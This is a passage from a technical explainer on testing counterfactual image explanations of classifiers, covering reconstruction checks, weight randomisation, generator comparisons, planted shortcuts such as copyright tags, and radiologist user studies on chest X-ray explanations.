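The common part c should contain what both sets share, such as healthy anatomy, and s should contain what is specific to one set, such as a tumour. One extra network is trained to predict from c which set a scan came from, and another is trained to predict s from c. The training rewards splits that make both networks fail. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, the method combines that scan's c with the s of a scan that has a tumour.

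He and Gori then ran a classifier on the results. Adding a tumour changed its decision for 95.3% of scans, and removing one did so for 91.4%. The figures for ACE, a diffusion method that follows the classifier's gradient, were 97.7% and 89.5%. Pictures made without using the classifier therefore changed its decision about as often as pictures made to change it. An accurate tumour classifier will respond when a realistic tumour appears, so a high rate of changed decisions is no evidence that a method has found what a particular classifier uses.

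He and Gori present independence from the classifier as an advantage, because following the classifier's gradient can bring its biases, such as a reliance on shortcuts, into the pictures. This is a fair point for someone studying the disease, but someone explaining the classifier is often looking for those biases. As with C-VCE, the method would produce the same pictures for every classifier, whether it recognised tumours by their shape or by a label in the corner of the scan.

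The pictures explain the difference between two sets of images. They can still serve as test inputs for a classifier, as C-VCE's can, but s may combine the tumour with anything else that differs between the two groups of scans, such as a bright border left by one hospital's scanner.

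## Testing an explanation before relying on it

A counterfactual picture may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, the kind of image the generator tends to produce, or an accident of the search. Kelly and colleagues note that these are hard to tell apart from the picture alone. A few experiments can help. The fastest come first below because they take seconds and may show that the others are not worth running.

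### Classify the reconstruction

To measure how much reconstruction alone changes the classifier's score, one can encode the input, decode it without any edit, and compare f(G(E(x))) with f(x). Cohen and colleagues ran this test on their chest X-ray autoencoder, with 500 images for each combination of classifier, disease and label. Reconstruction lowered the score by an average of 0.12 for X-rays labelled with the disease and 0.04 for those without it. They conclude that the autoencoder removes some features that cause high scores.

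These averages hide large differences between classifiers. The table gives the mean scores for an enlarged heart. The last two columns give the score for X-rays with the disease minus the score for those without it.

| Classifier | With disease: original, reconstructed | Without disease: original, reconstructed | Gap, original | Gap, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.19, 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
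| XRV-mimic_ch | 0.60, 0.57 | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| JF Healthcare | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.29, 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The JF Healthcare classifier loses two-thirds of the gap, so the autoencoder fails to preserve much of what the classifier uses to recognise an enlarged heart. In the earlier comparison, the classifier's explanation mostly changed the right side of the heart, but that may be only the part of its evidence that the autoencoder can reproduce.

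A lower starting score can also leave every frame of the video scoring below the X-ray it is supposed to explain. For XRV-all, the average score for X-rays of an enlarged heart drops from 0.53 to 0.40 before any edit, and Latent Shift's 5% increase then brings it to 0.45 at most.

If the two scores differ, the analyst can look for a better generator or limit the claim to the reconstruction. *GRAIL*, which explains classifiers of signals such as heartbeats by redrawing named regions of the signal, always reports the difference as part of the explanation. It can also treat the leftover shape of each region as an extra feature with its own share of the credit. The shares then add up exactly, but a cardiologist would have no name for the leftover shape.

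### Randomise the classifier's weights

One way to test an explanation method is to replace the trained classifier's weights with random ones, which removes everything it learned, and then generate the explanation again. If the new explanation looks the same as the original, the explanation cannot depend on what the classifier learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018, along with a second check that retrains the classifier on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be of no use for the task at hand.

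Cohen and colleagues randomised a classifier layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they explained 40 X-rays again and computed the rank correlation between the old and new pixel importances. The correlation fell faster for Latent Shift than for three gradient methods. The heat map from one of those methods, guided backpropagation, stayed very similar even after they had randomised much of the network. Latent Shift's explanations therefore depend on the classifier.

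A faster fall does not necessarily mean a better explanation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) finds that methods can score well because their explanations contain random variation. It also finds that randomising the top layers leaves some of the network's activity almost unchanged, so a low-noise explanation should still partly resemble the original. A sensible control is to run the method twice on the unaltered classifier. Latent Shift should give the same result both times, but a diffusion method that starts from random noise may not.

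For methods that edit pictures, it matters how the explanation changes when the network's layers are randomised. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) edits a photograph to strengthen a chosen output of a network. With the trained network, the edits moved a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards the chosen bird class. With some layers randomised, they moved it towards seemingly random targets. With more layers randomised, the penalty for altering the picture outweighed the network's signal and the edits stopped. Both changes are reassuring, but it would be worrying if a randomised network still produced the original edits.

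The test does not detect every problem with the generator. Suppose one latent number greys the hair and wrinkles the skin together, and another changes the background. The explanation for the trained classifier changes the hair and skin, while the explanation for a random classifier might change the background. If it does, the method passes because the two explanations differ, but its pictures still can't show whether the trained classifier uses hair or wrinkles.

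Methods that train the generator with the classifier, such as StylEx, need a new generator for each randomised classifier, because the old generator would still contain information from the original classifier. The fast version of GRAIL has the same limitation, because it learns to predict explanations for one model. C-VCE fails the test for any separate classifier, since its pictures don't depend on that classifier's weights.

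### Keep the classifier and change the generator

The next step is to explain the same decision with a generator that has a different design or was trained on different data. In the earlier portrait example, the comparison would show that the choice of generator affects whether the hair or the skin changes most, so the analyst would not conclude that the classifier relies mainly on either.

Agreement between generators is better evidence if they have little in common, because two generators trained on the same photographs can have the same gaps and tend to change the same properties together. Repeating the search with the same generator but a different random seed or step size can also help by revealing changes that come from the search itself.

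Cohen and colleagues did a small test of this kind when they compared autoencoders with different code lengths and found that the explanation of the same X-ray varied with the autoencoder. They also found that the range of scores a video could cover depended on the decoder.

*GRAIL* measures faithfulness by removing parts of a signal and correlating the resulting change in the classifier's output with each part's importance in the explanation. One version of the measure uses a generator to fill the gap realistically, and the other uses a cruder replacement. The table compares three generators on artificial signals.

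| Generator | Faithfulness with realistic replacement | Faithfulness with crude replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Diffusion model | 0.43 | 0.44 |

More expressive generators thus scored higher on one measure of faithfulness and lower on the other. The diffusion model's 0.43 may be too low, because the researchers averaged it over an eighth as many feature orderings. Even so, whether the Gaussian process looks like the best or the worst generator depends on the measure.

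A high faithfulness score also doesn't establish that the generator is accurate. The researchers tested the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates by checking how often real values fell below each level it predicted. The largest error was between 0.23 and 0.40, depending on the data. An error of 0.40 could mean that 90% of real values fell below a level that only 50% should have fallen below. These errors occurred on artificial signals and heartbeats, where the explanations had faithfulness scores of 0.87 and 0.83 with realistic replacement. The researchers could not calculate the same error for the autoencoder or the diffusion model, so it is unknown whether more expressive generators are better calibrated.

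A small change to the generator can alter what an explanation contains. For recordings from an engine sensor, GRAIL assigned only 18% of the credit to named features when the Gaussian process drew very smooth curves, so most of the explanation had no readable meaning. When the process drew rougher curves, named features received about half the credit. The smoother version still had the higher faithfulness score, 0.86 compared with 0.79.

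### Make each visible change alone

An edit to a latent code often changes several things, so the analyst should list them and test each on the original input. Suppose a counterfactual adds glasses and greys the hair, and the score for "old" rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Four pictures are enough to distinguish these classifiers:

| Classifier | Original | Glasses only | Grey hair only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
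| Uses only hair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Accepts either | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When there are many changes, testing every combination may be impractical. The analyst can at least add each change alone to the original picture and undo each one alone in the edited picture. Adding changes one at a time would suggest that neither of two changes matters to a classifier that needs both, and undoing them one at a time would suggest the same for a classifier that accepts either.

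The analyst can make many of these changes in a photo editor, or copy the glasses from the counterfactual into the original photograph. The edges of the pasted patch might affect the score. A good control is to paste the same region from the unedited reconstruction, because that patch has similar edges but no glasses.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built the dataset Two4Two for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*. A program draws two abstract animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. The researchers can change any one of the legs, colour, block shape, background or posture without changing anything else.

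They gave the training data two biases. Colour helped identify the animal when the legs were ambiguous. Block shape correlated with leg position but added no information about the class in the ambiguous cases. Background and posture were unrelated to the class. They then trained an invertible classifier, which reached 96.7% accuracy, and measured its response to each change. The last column gives the share of the variation in the output explained by a linear relationship with the feature.

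| Feature changed | Decisions reversed | Median change in logit | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 93% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 75% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 31% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.6% |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0% |

Changing the background reversed almost as many decisions as changing the block shape, but it raised the score about as often as it lowered it. A reversed decision on one picture therefore shows that the change affected the decision for that picture, but it is weak evidence that the classifier uses the feature consistently. To support a general claim, the analyst has to make the same change to many inputs and check that the score usually moves in the same direction.

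Sixt and colleagues also measured how much counterfactuals from the same classifier changed each feature. On the dataset's scales, the changes were 0.66 for leg position, 0.62 for block shape, 0.44 for colour and 0.05 for the background. Block shape changed more than colour, although colour had the larger and more consistent effect on the classifier. The amount a feature visibly changes is therefore a poor measure of its importance, even when the classifier itself generates the picture.

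The analyst should also look at the edited pictures to name each change. In DiDAE's test on railway cars, a program had labelled two dictionary directions "bin" and "travelling", but in the edited photographs both changed the body of the car.

### Plant a shortcut

These tests examine only changes that the explanation has already shown. To find out what it might miss, the analyst can train a copy of the classifier on data with a known shortcut and see whether the method reveals the shortcut. It is worth first confirming that the copy uses the shortcut, for instance by testing it on inputs where the shortcut points to the wrong class. As a control, the analyst can include a second feature unrelated to the class, like the background in Two4Two, which the explanations should leave unchanged.

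Bender, Herrmann and colleagues added a small copyright tag to the corner of CelebA photographs so that the tag correlated with smiling in the training data. They compared SCE with three other diffusion methods. The third column gives the share of reversals that carried over to a copy they trained, with a new random seed, to imitate the classifier. The last column gives the gain from using the counterfactuals to repair the classifier.

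| Method | Decisions reversed | Also reversed in the copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

DiME reversed more than twice as many decisions as ACE, but its images barely helped repair the classifier. Ranking the methods by the share of decisions they reversed would therefore have been misleading. All four methods did worse at repairing a vision transformer with the same shortcut. SCE's gain fell to 30.9%, and the gains of DiME and FastDiME were close to zero. A method that finds a shortcut in one network may therefore miss it in another.

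They also measured whether counterfactuals changed the right feature. Their dominant rate is how often the explanation changes the classifier's main feature, divided by how often that feature dominates. On Square, where the classifier had learned to rely on the irrelevant background, the ideal value was 1. SCE scored 1.04, ACE 0.37, FastDiME 0.07 and DiME 0.

A rate above 1 is also an error, because the explanation then shows the main feature too often. In the October 2026 successor, Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore replaced the rate r with exp(−|ln r|), which equals 1 only when r is 1. Rates of 0.5 and 2 both give 0.5. On this measure, DiDAE scored 0.97 on Square and SCE 0.82 in a new set of runs.

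DiDAE also had to find planted features in a dictionary of about 1,000 directions. Each picture in one artificial dataset contained several three-digit numbers from a set of 1,000. The class depended on whether 128 appeared, and 713 was a planted shortcut. DiDAE ranked the directions for these two numbers highest, and no other direction produced a verified change in the classifier's decision.

Finding the water-jet shortcut in the fireboat test was easier than finding an unknown shortcut would be. Bender, Kunz and colleagues planted it by using the dictionary's own water-jet direction to select the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain the right direction. The repair is stronger evidence. After retraining, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet, where a classifier that relied on water jets would have made mistakes, and only from 98.8%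 to 99.3% on photographs with one.

The gain from repairing a classifier also depends on who reviews the counterfactuals. On faces, the gain fell from 32.7% when an oracle judged every counterfactual to 20.9% when a person labelled each DiDAE direction once. On Square, it hardly changed. A low gain may therefore come from coarse feedback as well as from poor counterfactuals.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to medical images in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. They adapt a pretrained image generator to make small, local changes to X-rays, and report that the resulting counterfactuals can be used to detect and reduce shortcut learning in a medical classifier.

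A method that finds one planted shortcut may still miss others. A copyright tag has a fixed position and a sharp outline, whereas a scanner's effect on contrast may cover the whole image. The planted feature should therefore resemble the one the analyst is worried about.

### Try the edit on a retrained classifier

If an edit works only because of irregularities in one network's weights, it will probably fail on a retrained copy, so Bender, Herrmann and colleagues measure the percentage of reversals that carry over to such a copy. A high percentage can come from very few reversals. On Square, every reversal by ACE carried over, but ACE had reversed only 3.4% of decisions. The successor paper therefore also counts how often the most confident attempt for each original picture reverses the decisions of both the classifier and the copy.

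The test rules out some adversarial changes but not all. Bender, Kunz and colleagues warn that it would miss a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data, as it missed the masks and textures that SCE painted on some faces.

There is also a more basic ambiguity, because different functions can agree on every real picture. In the earlier two-pixel example, every real picture has two equally bright pixels, and f(x) = 10x₁ − 9x₂ changes class at 0.6. Suppose a copy, trained on real pictures to imitate f, learns the average brightness, (x₁ + x₂)/2, which equals f on every real picture. The starting picture for both f and the copy has brightness 0.4.

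| Edited picture | Output of f | Output of the copy | Does the reversal carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| (0.411, 0.390) | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |

The first edit would also work on any other classifier that learned these data well, so it shows little about what is peculiar to f. The second fails the test, but it shows that f responds to the two pixels in opposite ways. The first is better for learning what makes pictures look like the other class, but someone checking f for weaknesses needs both.

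Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by testing the edit on copies trained to imitate f and on independent classifiers trained on the true labels, preferably from different data. If the edit works on the copies but not on the independent classifiers, it probably reflects something particular to f. If it works on all of them, it may reflect evidence that any good classifier would use, or a shortcut common to all the training data.

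Edits can also fail this test because they stop too close to the decision boundary. The refused loan applicant needs a total of $225,000, and a balance of $30,000 gives exactly that. A retrained rule with a threshold of $226,000 would refuse the application again, although both rules use salary and savings in the same way. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) studied this failure in classifiers that combine many randomly trained models, such as random forests. After retraining, simple counterfactuals often worked less than half the time, and less than 20% of the time on the most complex dataset. The analyst should move a failed edit a little further past the boundary and retest it before treating the failure as a sign of an adversarial change.

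### What people conclude from the pictures

An explanation can pass these tests and still mislead its reader. Cohen and colleagues asked two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, to rate from 1 to 5 their confidence in 240 predictions that a chest X-ray showed one of six diseases. Half the predictions were wrong. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three gradient heat maps and once with a Latent Shift video and heat map.

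With Latent Shift, the radiologists' confidence rose on a five-point scale by an average of 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points for false positives (p = 0.57). An explanation that helped catch errors would lower confidence in false positives. The two changes differ by only 0.11 points, so the videos did little to help the radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for the false positives and were concerned about overconfidence, though they note that some labels may have been wrong.

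*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports the same experiment by disease. The best result was for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false positives. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. Some of this improvement may be chance, because these were the best two of six diseases and each disease had only 20 correct and 20 incorrect predictions.

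In the study, the classifier sometimes mistook an implanted port (a small device for giving drugs) for a mass. The video showed this by shrinking the port. A radiologist also suspected that the classifier was using chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung. These ideas are easier to check, because an analyst could erase the port or tube from the original X-ray and run the classifier again.

Cohen and colleagues compared their videos only with heat maps, so the study can't show whether the radiologists would have done as well without any explanation. In their study of Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues included a simpler alternative, a grid of ordinary pictures sorted by the classifier's output. They assigned each of 240 people to see either this grid, counterfactuals or automatically discovered concepts, and then to judge whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. The table shows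 the percentage of correct answers from the 192 participants who remained after exclusions.

| Feature | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All features | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

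The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted pictures was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid, but led more of them to think that the background mattered. The background had changed by only 0.05, yet 21 people noticed the change and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. The counterfactuals came from the classifier's own inverse, so avoiding a separate generator did not prevent this mistake. Testing the effect of the background alone would have corrected it.

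*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of studies with clinicians, is more favourable. Explanations based on examples, including counterfactuals, were covered by 11 of its studies and gave the most consistently positive results. In the largest, with 118 participants, counterfactuals from a GAN did better than LIME and another heat map method on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. But trust is useful only if it is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, and the radiologists' ratings suggest that this isn't guaranteed. Diagnostic accuracy improved in two smaller studies, one in which 10 participants saw evidence for and against a diagnosis and another in which 16 saw similar cases, though neither format necessarily involves a generated counterfactual.

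Other recent studies test counterfactual images for different purposes. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) found that ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish diffusion counterfactuals from real retinal images. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (2026), participants see a patient's X-ray and choose between generated versions that show other conditions. Realistic images may be valuable for teaching, but neither task measures whether someone understands what information a classifier uses.

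### From results to conclusions

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The reconstruction gets a clearly different score from the original | The edit explains how f treats the reconstruction. Find a better generator before explaining the original decision. |
| Randomising the weights leaves the same edit | The edit does not depend on what f learned. Discard the explanation. |
| The edit depends on the weights, but a new generator gives a different one | f accepts both edits, and the generator influenced which one appeared. Do not rank the properties by how much they changed. |
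| A visible change has no effect when added alone or undone alone | The change probably only accompanied the real cause, unless several redundant changes are present. Test combinations before ruling it out. |
| A change made alone reverses the decision on one input, but has no consistent direction across others | f responds to the change on this input. There is little evidence of a general rule. |
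| A change made alone moves the score the same way on many inputs | f uses the property, or something that the edit always changes with it. |
| The edit works on imitations of f but not on independent classifiers | The edit probably reveals something particular to f. |
| The edit works on every classifier tried | It may reveal real evidence for the class, a shortcut common to the data, or an adversarial pattern that carries over. Check by making the visible change alone. |
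| The edit fails on retrained copies even after moving past the boundary | The edit may be adversarial, or may reveal a peculiarity of f that the copies lack. |
| The method misses a planted shortcut that the classifier uses | A property's absence from the explanations is no evidence that f ignores it. |
| The method finds the planted shortcut and leaves an unrelated feature alone | A similar property's absence is some evidence that f does not use it. |
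| Readers become more confident in right and wrong predictions alike | The pictures are persuasive but do not help people to catch errors. |
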